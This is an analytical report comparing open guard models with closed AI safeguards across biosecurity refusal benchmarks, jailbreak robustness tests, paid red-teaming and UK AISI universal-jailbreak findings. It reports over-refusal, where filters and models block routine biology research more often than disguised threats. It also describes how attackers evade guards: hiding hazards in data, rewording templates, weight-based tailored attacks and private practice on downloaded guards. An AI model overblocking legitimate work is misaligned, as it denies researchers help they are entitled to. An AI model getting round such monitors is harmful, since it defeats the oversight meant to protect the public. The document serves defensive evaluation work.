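*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, shows how much context matters. The best guardrail judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly. On complete tasks, an agent without a guardrail finished 62.2% safely and 37.8% unsafely. Adding the best guardrail reduced the unsafe results only modestly and did not increase the share of tasks finished safely. A guardrail can stop an agent from doing harm without helping it find a safe way to finish the task.

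Open guard models for agents also vary by task. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, mozilla.ai tested several on instructions hidden in emails and tables. A small classifier called PIGuard found 96% of those in emails, with 79% precision, and 94% of those in tables, with 88% precision. Another classifier, Sentinel, found 82% in emails but only 2% in tables.

mozilla.ai also asked two general-purpose judging models whether an agent had called the right function with the right details. The F1 score was 0.38 for GLIDER and 0.50 at best for FlowJudge. FlowJudge also gave different verdicts when the team repeated the test. Neither model was designed for this task, so better ones may exist. *AgentDoG* (2026), for instance, describes an open guardrail built for agents, which classifies unsafe behaviour by its source, the way the agent fails and the resulting harm.

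OpenAI's closed monitor for GPT-6 Astra checks the model's reasoning and actions throughout a task, so it has much of the context that SingGuard-NSFA lacks.

### Guard models and disguised biological threats

The best evidence for comparing how open and closed safeguards cover dangerous subjects comes from biology, because outsiders have tested both kinds there. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes an August 2026 test of six guard models, run shortly after Mistral AI released Shieldstral. LatchBio, a San Francisco company that tests AI models on biology tasks, gave each guard 33 disguised threats and 40 routine research tasks.

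The threats looked like ordinary laboratory requests, but the hazard was hidden in the accompanying data. Guard models cannot open files, so LatchBio pasted the data into the prompt. LatchBio ran each guard on each task three times and used the majority verdict. It gave gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral a short biosecurity policy, while the other four used their own categories.

Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 25 of 33 (76%), but it also flagged 22 of the 40 routine tasks (55%). gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 8 threats (24%) and flagged 11 routine tasks (28%), so it was slightly more likely to flag a routine task than a threat. Qwen3Guard flagged 14 routine tasks and WildGuard flagged 11.

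A guard that passed everything would have been right on 40 of the 73 tasks. Llama Guard 4 was right on 43 and gpt-oss-safeguard on 37. With so few tasks, even the gap between Llama Guard 4's 76% and 55% could be due to chance.

Shieldstral did no better. On average, it scored the threats 0.005 and the legitimate routine tasks 0.072, so it rated the routine tasks as more dangerous. A randomly chosen threat scored higher than a randomly chosen routine task only 41% of the time, which isn't clearly worse than guessing in a sample of this size. A deployer could not have fixed this by moving the threshold, because Shieldstral got no more than 40 tasks right at any threshold.

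The guards often gave irrelevant reasons. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for biological and other indiscriminate weapons 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to threats. These totals apparently count each of the three runs separately. When Llama Guard 4 did catch a threat, it usually cited code interpreter abuse. It may have been reacting to a script or data file. If so, a criminal could avoid detection by presenting the same request differently. Qwen3Guard labelled a malaria-control project as sexual content and a study of influenza's family tree as a jailbreak.

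The routine tasks that the guards flagged most often all mentioned a well-known disease or hazard, such as Ebola, malaria or *Salmonella*. LatchBio suspects that the guards associate these names with danger and give too little weight to the user's purpose. This would explain why they flag harmless vaccine projects, which have to name the disease, and miss disguised threats, which can leave such names out.

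gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning offers more clues. It mentioned the policy in most runs and often discussed whether the work was "dual-use", but in 84% of its runs on threats it concluded that the request was legitimate. In one case, it accepted the cover story of ordinary crop improvement without examining the data. When it correctly flagged a threat, its reasoning was typically more than twice as long as when it missed one (a median of 343 words compared with 141). On routine tasks, longer reasoning more often ended in a mistake.

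The error was partly due to LatchBio's policy, which classed defensive biology as safe if it provides no meaningful help towards making a weapon. gpt-oss-safeguard identified the malaria project as defensive but flagged it on the grounds that such a specific design could provide that kind of help. A policy with examples of permitted research might have prevented this error. It would probably have helped less with the missed threats, where the model has to work out what the data contain.

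LatchBio acknowledges that these tasks differ from those used to train some of the guards. A biologist would use specialised software to identify an unfamiliar sequence, but the guards had to judge it as raw text. WildGuard sometimes produced repeated words or invented sequences instead of a verdict. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well guard models catch openly dangerous questions, but it does suggest that a deployer who serves biologists should not rely on any of these models to recognise a concealed threat.

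### Closed services on the same benchmark

LatchBio took its tasks from a larger benchmark it had developed with another company, American Wetware. The full benchmark contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 disguised threats. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used it to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The team tested 16 configurations. Each combined a model with a harness, the software that lets the model open files and use tools. Every configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on threats, with Anthropic's Opus models the strictest on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than threats, though a safeguard should do the opposite.

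Most refusals came from the companies' filters. With GPT-5.5, for instance, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this pattern to surface wording. The routine tasks contained many terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the people who wrote the threats had avoided obvious warning signs.

They also cite a strong correlation (0.91) between a configuration's refusals on routine tasks and on threats. This is weaker evidence than the higher refusal rate on routine work, because a strict system will refuse more of everything whether it reacts to wording or to real danger.

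To test whether reasoning would help, the team asked the models to decide whether to accept or refuse each of the same tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of threats, up from 13% when they were only asked to do the work. The gain is small, and the filters blocked so many requests that they left few model decisions to count. GPT-5.5 also became stricter with legitimate work. In one configuration, it rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked.

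The team counted the roughly one in ten runs that produced no usable result as not blocked, so the true refusal rates may be slightly higher. Some of the routine tasks also carry risk. Wintermute and colleagues describe them as a measure of how strict a company has chosen to be, since the underlying methods have already appeared in journals. The companies behind the benchmark also have an interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the paper's senior authors, describing his daily use of frontier AI for bioengineering as frustrating.

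LatchBio later tested an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6 and found that it refused more than half of the threats and completed more than half of the routine tasks, whichever harness it used. No other model LatchBio had tested did both. Grok detected when a harmless cover story conflicted with the attached data, and it distinguished projects to neutralise a toxin from projects to redesign one. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself rather than a filter.

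This result suggests that recognising a concealed threat takes a capable model that can examine the data. A small guard model that reads the prompt once is much less likely to recognise one. LatchBio also reports that the updated version was much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6, so xAI had changed the model's behaviour after release. But "more than half" could still mean many missed threats, and LatchBio does not give the exact rates.

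### Why these results are not a head-to-head test

Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the threats in LatchBio's test, while the strictest closed configuration refused 62% in the earlier test. Llama Guard 4's 55% on routine tasks is also well within the closed services' range. Readers comparing these figures directly might conclude that a free 12-billion-parameter model protects against biological threats better than Anthropic's safeguards do.

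The tests differ too much to compare their results directly. LatchBio tested the guards on 33 of the 46 threats and 40 of the 61 routine tasks, and the tasks it left out may have been easier or harder. It also gave the guards the data as text in a single prompt, while the closed models worked as agents, opening files and running tools over many steps. A filter could block them at any step, which gives a closed service more chances to catch a threat but also to interrupt legitimate work.

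A refusal also means something different in each test. A guard model's refusal comes from a single classifier, while a closed service's may come from any of several classifiers or from the main model. Wintermute and colleagues could separate the main model's refusals from the service's blocks, but could not tell which part of the service had blocked a request.

A closer comparison would send the same prompts, with the data in the same form, to both the guard models and the closed services. Results for a closed service would still reflect all its components together unless the company revealed which one had acted.

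### Direct questions about dangerous biology

Many people seeking dangerous information would ask for it directly, and closed services do much better at refusing such requests. BioTIER measures this with 542 prompts written by 15 specialists, of which a model should refuse 398 and answer 144. Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Three smaller language models judged whether each answer contained what the user had requested.

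| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | closed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | closed |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | closed |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | closed |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1% | open |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | closed |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.1% | open |
| GLM 5.2 | 33.4% | open |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | open |

Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. So did Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller closed model from Anthropic, which refused only 41.1% because Anthropic concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models. A later evaluation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests that high scores remain unusual, since Beam ranked second among 13 models with 64.6%.

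Even the best models had a gap in their coverage. One theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the top four Claude models answered. Marshall and colleagues do not name the theme, for safety reasons, but report that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it.

Marshall and colleagues also found that Google changed its safeguards during the study. When they retested four leading models on 2 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5% in May. All of its refusals in May came from the model itself, but nearly all of those in July came from Google's service, which suggests that Google had put a new filter in front of the same model. The share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered hardly changed.

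This is the clearest public evidence of how much a classifier can add to a model's own refusals, here about 28 percentage points. The filter presumably also blocked many prompts that Gemini would have refused anyway, so its total block rate must have been considerably higher than 28%.

Two of the other retested models became more permissive. GPT-5.5's score fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. So a company can change what its safeguards cover within weeks without renaming the model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* announces a public tracker for this reason. A downloaded guard model keeps the same coverage until its deployer changes it.

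Most models answered more than 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and most of their mistaken refusals were on questions close to dangerous topics. These results look much better than those on BioSecBench-Refusal, where GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter failed to complete 44% of the routine research tasks, although the model answered at least 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts. BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, while the research tasks involve practical work with real data. A student is therefore much less likely than a working biologist to have a harmless request blocked.

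Benchmarks also differ on which biology prompts a model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set applies the same task to an ordinary human protein, then to one from a serious pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts.

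Weidener and colleagues argue that refusing more often doesn't make a model better at recognising risk. They measure recognition with Youden's J, recall minus the false positive rate. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than in earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting the riskiest prompts, so the new version must have been refusing more harmless prompts.

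However, RefusalBench assigns risk by the target of the work, not its purpose. One of its high-risk prompts requests a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, though such proteins can be used to neutralise toxins. BioSecBench-Refusal classes a very similar task, designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as routine because it resembles antivenom research. Refusing both requests would raise a model's score on RefusalBench and lower it on BioSecBench-Refusal.

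BioTIER's results for open-weight models also leave out a protection that deployers could add, since Marshall and colleagues don't mention using guard models with them. If a deployer added one to gpt-oss-120b and it caught half of the dangerous prompts that the model would otherwise answer, the combined refusal rate would rise from 47% to about 74%, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's in July. LatchBio's test can't show whether any current guard model would catch that many, because the threats in that test were disguised and most of those in BioTIER are not.

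## Resistance to deliberate attack

LatchBio disguised the threats in its test but did not rewrite any that a guard caught. A determined attacker would keep trying. Many tests of resistance to attack run a fixed list of attack prompts through a classifier only once. In adaptive red-teaming, by contrast, people or programs learn from each failed attempt and continue until they break the system or run out of time.

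A guard can catch most attacks on a fixed list and still be easy to beat. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) combined 100 plainly dangerous requests with 84 jailbreak texts from the internet. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the combinations, but every request got past it with at least one text, so an attacker who tried all 84 would have succeeded every time. Chance alone would give a similar result. If each text had an independent 10% chance of working, all 84 would fail for only about one request in 7,000.

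Published success rates for prompt injection have the same problem. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports, from developers' own figures, that attackers with ten attempts succeed about half the time. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 7%, and a developer could truthfully publish either number.

Most published results on guard models come from fixed lists, and most of those on closed safeguards come from adaptive red-teaming.

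### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports tests of ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets, including jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023, and Young's team wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy at 85.3%, with 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

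Young suspects that the guard's training data included the public prompts or very similar text (contamination). A guard could then score well by recognising familiar prompts and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

Part of the drop comes from the different share of harmless prompts in each set. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that passed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even without contamination. Recall doesn't depend on this share. Young doesn't report recall for each set, but the published totals are enough to estimate it.

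| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Estimated recall, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% → 34% | 91% → 29% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87% → 42% | 85% → 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 85% → 47% | 83% → 43% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 58% → 30% | 34% → 24% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56% → 50% | 51% → 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% → 25% | 22% → 19% |

These estimates assume that each guard passed all ten harmless prompts in the new set. If a guard flagged some of them, its recall on the new prompts would be up to seven points higher than estimated. The harmless prompts in the paper's list of sources sum to 100 more than its stated total, and the estimates use the stated total.

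The drop is real for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian, at 40 points or more. It nearly disappears for Llama Guard 3, because it missed about four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young's conclusion that every guard did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong.

Sampling error can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the new set, so Qwen3Guard's accuracy on similar prompts would probably be between 26% and 42%, still far below 91%. But the margin accounts only for random sampling error, and the new prompts weren't drawn at random. Young acknowledges that the team may have favoured styles of attack that it expected to work.

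The new prompts may also be harder. Most of the public prompts are explicit requests for something harmful or use a well-known jailbreak, while many of the new ones resemble questions from a researcher or a company's security team. A guard could fail on the new prompts even if it had not memorised the public ones.

Some of the labels are debatable too. One of Young's "boundary cases" asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and the scoring apparently counted it as a miss when a guard let these cases through. In another new prompt, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. Young reports close agreement among the annotators, but none of Llama Guard's categories covers refund requests, so a guard that let this prompt through was following its taxonomy.

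Qwen3Guard is less sensitive to input format than some of its competitors. Its accuracy varied by one point across seven ways of presenting the prompts, while ShieldGemma 2B's varied by more than 20.

Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for unfamiliar attacks because its accuracy fell least. But it caught only 49.9% of all harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, which leaves about 38% without a readable verdict. Young also found that it answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of cases, and that NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6%. If the deployer's software blocks any prompt that doesn't get a clear "safe", the user never sees the guard's answer, but if it blocks only on a clear "unsafe", the prompt goes through.

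### Memorised attacks

Rewording a known attack without changing its logic is one way to separate contamination from difficulty. Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, did this with a published attack template. They tested 13 guard models and two versions of a general-purpose Mistral model. The table gives the share of dangerous requests that each of five guards missed. For the templates, a request counts as missed if any of five variants got past the guard.

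| Guard model | Plain request | Published template | Reworded template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 2% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 15% | 68% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 33% | 80% |

Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models may have been trained on the template or something similar. The evidence is stronger for Granite Guardian. In every variant of the published template, three of its four models flagged at least 92% of harmless requests, so they were apparently reacting to the template rather than the requests. ShieldGemma flagged none of these requests. Another possible explanation is that the new wording is a better attack, since Llama Guard 3 also did much worse on it.

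The study includes one adaptive test, in which a program uses a guard's weights to tailor an attack to that guard. At the weakest setting, the attack got past the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average. At the strongest, it succeeded 81% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The Granite Guardian models also fell in this range, although IBM had trained them on attacks of the same type.

These results probably overstate how well the guards do against ordinary attackers, because all 100 dangerous requests were blatant. When the researchers rewrote the requests by hand in less direct language, the share that Llama Guard 3 8B missed rose from 1% to 32%. But they didn't test whether a main model would have answered the requests that got through.

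### Anthropic's paid attackers

Anthropic tests its classifiers by paying people to break them. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and asked for one jailbreak strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The largest rewards were between $25,000 and $35,000.

Other language models graded the answers against a list of key points for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it got at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy was a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

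| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Succeeded on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Probe and classifier | about 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The final system's vulnerability discovery rate is about a quarter of the oldest system's, but it is based on a single discovery. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system may well be harder to break, but these counts are too small to establish that.

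Anthropic also changed the test. For the cascade and the final system, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on. It raised the rewards for strategies that worked on every question, cut those for narrower ones, and stopped charging queries against participants' credits. Practice questions probably made discoveries more likely. Free queries could have lowered the discovery rate, because people who don't have to ration their attempts will make more of them for each discovery. The main model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the oldest classifiers to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the newest, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little.

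The time participants needed to find attacks didn't increase steadily from one system to the next either. The one strategy that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took a mean of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30. Participants reported most of these times themselves.

The zeros in the last column also depend on who took part. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper reports no universal jailbreaks for the final system. Cunningham and colleagues thank two government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking "various versions", but don't specify which.

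Anthropic grades the answers because some jailbreaks make them worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% under one attack that worked against the older classifiers and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the safeguard this way may receive poor instructions. The studies of guard models would still count both attacks as complete successes, because they record only the guard's classification.

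### What the UK's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is the closest to an independent judge of closed safeguards because it attacks those of several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, states that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. AISI required the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which is a stricter standard than Anthropic's.

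In attacks seeking help with biological misuse, one system took an expert 10 minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as progress "between model generations". But the institute doesn't name the two systems, which may come from different companies, and it describes only one successful attack on each. The 10-minute attack also used a weakness that was already public, so the ratio depends partly on whether someone had already published a weakness.

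AISI found less progress outside biology, and even some recent systems failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work a company puts into its defences. Whether a service is closed is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist attack.

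In 2026, AISI's testers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The software vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch in July 2026, some within hours. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026, states that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini.

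An ordinary criminal would probably need longer than AISI's testers. For an earlier test of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so they could attack others separately. Such access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so "six hours" is a poor estimate of how long the safeguards would hold up in public use.

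### Figures without a common unit

Young's 33.8%, Anthropic's 0.0051 and AISI's seven hours all describe resistance to attack, but there is no way to convert one into another.

| Tester | What counts as a success for the attacker | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Young; Bassani and Sanchez | one harmful prompt passes the guard | share of prompts |
| Anthropic | one strategy gets detailed answers to at least six of eight questions | discoveries per thousand queries |
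| AISI | one strategy gets accurate answers across a range of requests | hours of expert work |

Anthropic's rate of one discovery in 198,000 queries doesn't mean that the classifiers stopped 99.9995% of attacks, because a participant may send thousands of queries while developing one strategy. Many of those queries will be failed drafts or small variations, and some may have produced a harmful answer to one or two questions without counting as a high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes, and a different cut-off would change the rate.

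Anthropic has one figure that is more like those for guard models. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on a fixed list of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against an activation probe alone. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the combinations in Bassani and Sanchez's test, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. An attack on Anthropic's list counted as a success only if the main model had also given a harmful answer, and the list covers only weapons. Anthropic's team had also set the probe's threshold to refuse no more than 0.1% of ordinary conversations, while the guard models ran without a target false positive rate.

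### Whether published weights help attackers

AISI's expert spent seven hours attacking a system that only its owner could run. With an open-source guard model, anyone can practice an attack in private for as long as they like, which is the main security argument against publishing the weights.

If an open guard were as hard to break as Anthropic's final system, with one serious weakness per 198,000 queries, an attacker could download it and run that many queries without anyone else knowing, whereas a company running a closed service can monitor and close the accounts that send them. At 50 milliseconds per check, the speed of Ant Group's SingGuard in its faster mode, the queries would take less than three hours. The attacker would still need time to test the finished prompts on the main model, but those prompts would already pass the guard.

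Access to a guard's weights also lets attackers run the tailored attack in Bassani and Sanchez's study. Without the weights, they have to infer a classifier's weak points from its decisions. OpenAI can fix its classifiers for every user at once, but each deployer has to update a downloaded guard separately.

Defenders can use the weights too. Bengio and colleagues list security research among the benefits of open models, and the two studies of guard models are examples. Young excluded commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, and Bassani and Sanchez also excluded them. Someone deploying Granite Guardian can therefore learn from published work that the model may flag a harmless request because of the template around it.

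Deployers can also make their copy different from the one attackers practise on by retraining it on attacks it missed, moving the threshold, rewriting the policy or adding a second guard. Keeping such changes private might serve a similar purpose to keeping the key secret when an encryption algorithm is public. However, an attack on one version of a guard may still work on another, whereas changing a cryptographic key makes earlier guesses worthless.

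There is little evidence on how much such changes help. Bassani and Sanchez tested the original Llama Guard and a stricter version that NVIDIA had retrained. At its weakest setting, the tailored attack got past the original 42% of the time and the retrained version 15% of the time. At its strongest, the rates were 99% and 81%, so retraining helped much less. In both cases, the attack program had the weights of the version it was attacking. The study didn't test whether an attack developed using only the original's weights would also work on the retrained version.

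Keeping weights secret isn't enough to prevent successful attacks either. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had only API access to the models, and they still found 21 high-risk vulnerabilities across the four systems.

Published weights probably help attackers when a deployer installs a popular guard with its standard settings, because attackers can practise on an identical copy. The advantage shrinks if the deployer tests and modifies the guard, but a small company may not have the skill or time to do so. The attacker's advantage is irrelevant when the person running the model wants the harmful answer, because that person can switch the monitoring off, as the UK AI Security Institute points out.

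### What a fair common test would need

In a common test, attackers would need the same questions, time and money for each system, and testers would have to grade the answers the same way. Ideally, every classifier would guard the same main model. That is difficult for Anthropic's final system, because its probe is tied to one main model. Testers could instead compare each guarded model with the same model unguarded, as Anthropic already does in its grading.

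Each system should also have the same false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues' limit of 0.1% of public chatbot conversations would be a reasonable starting point. The test should include harmless requests in the same style as the attacks, because ordinary conversations contain few of them.

Attackers should be tested against the open guards both with and without access to the weights. The difference in their success would show how much it helps them to practise privately, which nobody has measured. In a third condition, attackers would have only the original weights but face a guard the deployer had retrained, which would show how well retraining works as a defence. The organisers would have to write new questions and keep them private until the test was over, so that no guard could have been trained on them.

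The test would need roughly 900,000 queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, if the true rates were those that Anthropic reported for its oldest and newest systems. That is more than four times the number of queries the newest system received. Recording how long each team takes to find its first universal jailbreak might need fewer queries, but it would require many separate teams.

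Companies would also have to agree to take part. AISI has the expertise to run such a test, but it gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. In October 2026, the Indian Express reported that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, including its safeguards (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). In September, however, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

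## Which parts of a closed safeguard can be rebuilt, and how late

A deployer that serves an open-weight model from its own machines controls the traffic just as OpenAI or Anthropic does, so it could in principle copy every part of their safeguards. But it would have to find or build the classifiers, and it would need data and staff to run them well.

The table gives two dates for each part of a closed safeguard, that of the first public account of a closed version and that of the first open release. One of the open releases is HaloGuard, a guard model that the American company Astroware AI describes in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026).

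| Part | Closed version first documented | First open release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an answer together with its prompt | January 2026 (Anthropic) | December 2023 (Llama Guard) | none, open version 25 months earlier |
| Classifying an answer during generation | January 2025 (Anthropic) | September 2025 (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | 8 months |
| Reading a written policy at run time | August 2025 (OpenAI, with GPT-5) | October 2025 (gpt-oss-safeguard) | about 3 months |
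| Training data generated from a constitution | January 2025 (Anthropic) | July 2026 (HaloGuard) | 17 months |
| Activation probe | 2025 in research, December 2025 on live traffic (Anthropic) | method public, ready-made probe not established | none for the method |
| Specialist biological or cyber classifier | January 2025 (Anthropic) | not established | unknown |
| Calibration on real traffic | January 2025 (Anthropic) | each deployer must do it | does not apply |
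| Paid red-teaming | January 2025 (Anthropic) | not established | unknown |
| Account histories | 2025 (OpenAI, with GPT-5) | not established | unknown |
| Rapid-response team | 2026 (OpenAI) | not established | unknown |

"Not established" means that there is no confirmed date, and such a tool or programme may well exist.

The dates for closed versions are also uncertain, because companies can start using a method long before they describe it, or only afterwards. Anthropic published its first classifiers in January 2025 and was using them with Claude Opus 4 by the end of May. Counting from May instead of January shortens the delay for classification during generation from eight months to four, and the delay for constitution-based training data from 17 months to 13.

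### Parts that deployers can download

Llama Guard could already judge an answer together with the user's question in 2023. Anthropic's exchange classifier also re-checks the answer as it grows, which a deployer could imitate by running Llama Guard every 50 tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, that would take 20 runs and process about 30,500 tokens if each run started from scratch. Software that keeps the results for text it has already processed would process little more than 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues credit this kind of caching with making their exchange classifier practical to run. However, Meta trained Llama Guard on complete answers, so it might do worse on unfinished ones.

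Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, announced Qwen3Guard on 23 September 2025. Deployers may struggle to run the streaming version. İSKİ AI Team's *Qwen3Guard Stream 4B bnb fp4*, a page for a compressed copy of the model, reports that vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, doesn't support the streaming version. The compressed copy needs about 2.7 gigabytes of GPU memory for its weights instead of 8 and takes about 30 milliseconds per check, so the main obstacle is probably the engineering rather than memory or delay.

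The delay was short for policy-reading classifiers because OpenAI released the open version itself. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trained the closed original, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on whether content broke a policy.

OpenAI reports that on its internal test, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5%, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 46.3% and the closed Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The extra training given to gpt-oss-safeguard-120b therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the ordinary open-weight model and the closed classifier. The remaining gap might be due to a larger model, better examples or both, but OpenAI gives no breakdown.

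Running the classifier as OpenAI does is also expensive. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and gives Safety Reasoner a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. A deployer can do the same with gpt-oss-safeguard, but a small company may not want to spend that much on checking.

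OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner to check images and videos while its generators are still producing them, which the text-only gpt-oss-safeguard cannot do.

### Probes and synthetic data

A deployer with the model's weights can train its own activation probe without waiting for anyone to release one, because researchers described the basic method in 2016.

Training the probe also takes fairly few resources. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training exchanges for it and found that adding more didn't help. Their labels were graded scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. A deployer has no such classifier, but the team got similar results with the plain harmful-or-harmless labels from its synthetic data.

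Open weights also allow a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier. The deployer can copy the main model's last layer, retrain the copy to classify prompts, and keep the original for generating answers. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, this worked about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter as much compute as the main model. Their illustrative figure for the retrained layer was 4.25% of the main model's compute. But a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which used 0.6%.

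Because each probe fits only one model, a deployer who changes open-weight models twice a year has to train and test a new probe each time. If deployers shared a probe for each popular model, they would avoid much of this work.

Constitution-based training data took longer to appear in an open guard. Astroware presents HaloGuard as the first deployable open guard built this way, though there may have been an earlier one. HaloGuard's constitution has 29 policies on harmful content and 17 sets of ordinary harmless topics, which divide into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one with the same topic and vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a fire investigator's question about how to detect accelerants.

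Of the 1.26 million examples, 48% are harmless prompts close to a harmful topic and 35% are harmful prompts. This mix should discourage the model from flagging a prompt just because it contains an alarming word, a common fault in LatchBio's biology test.

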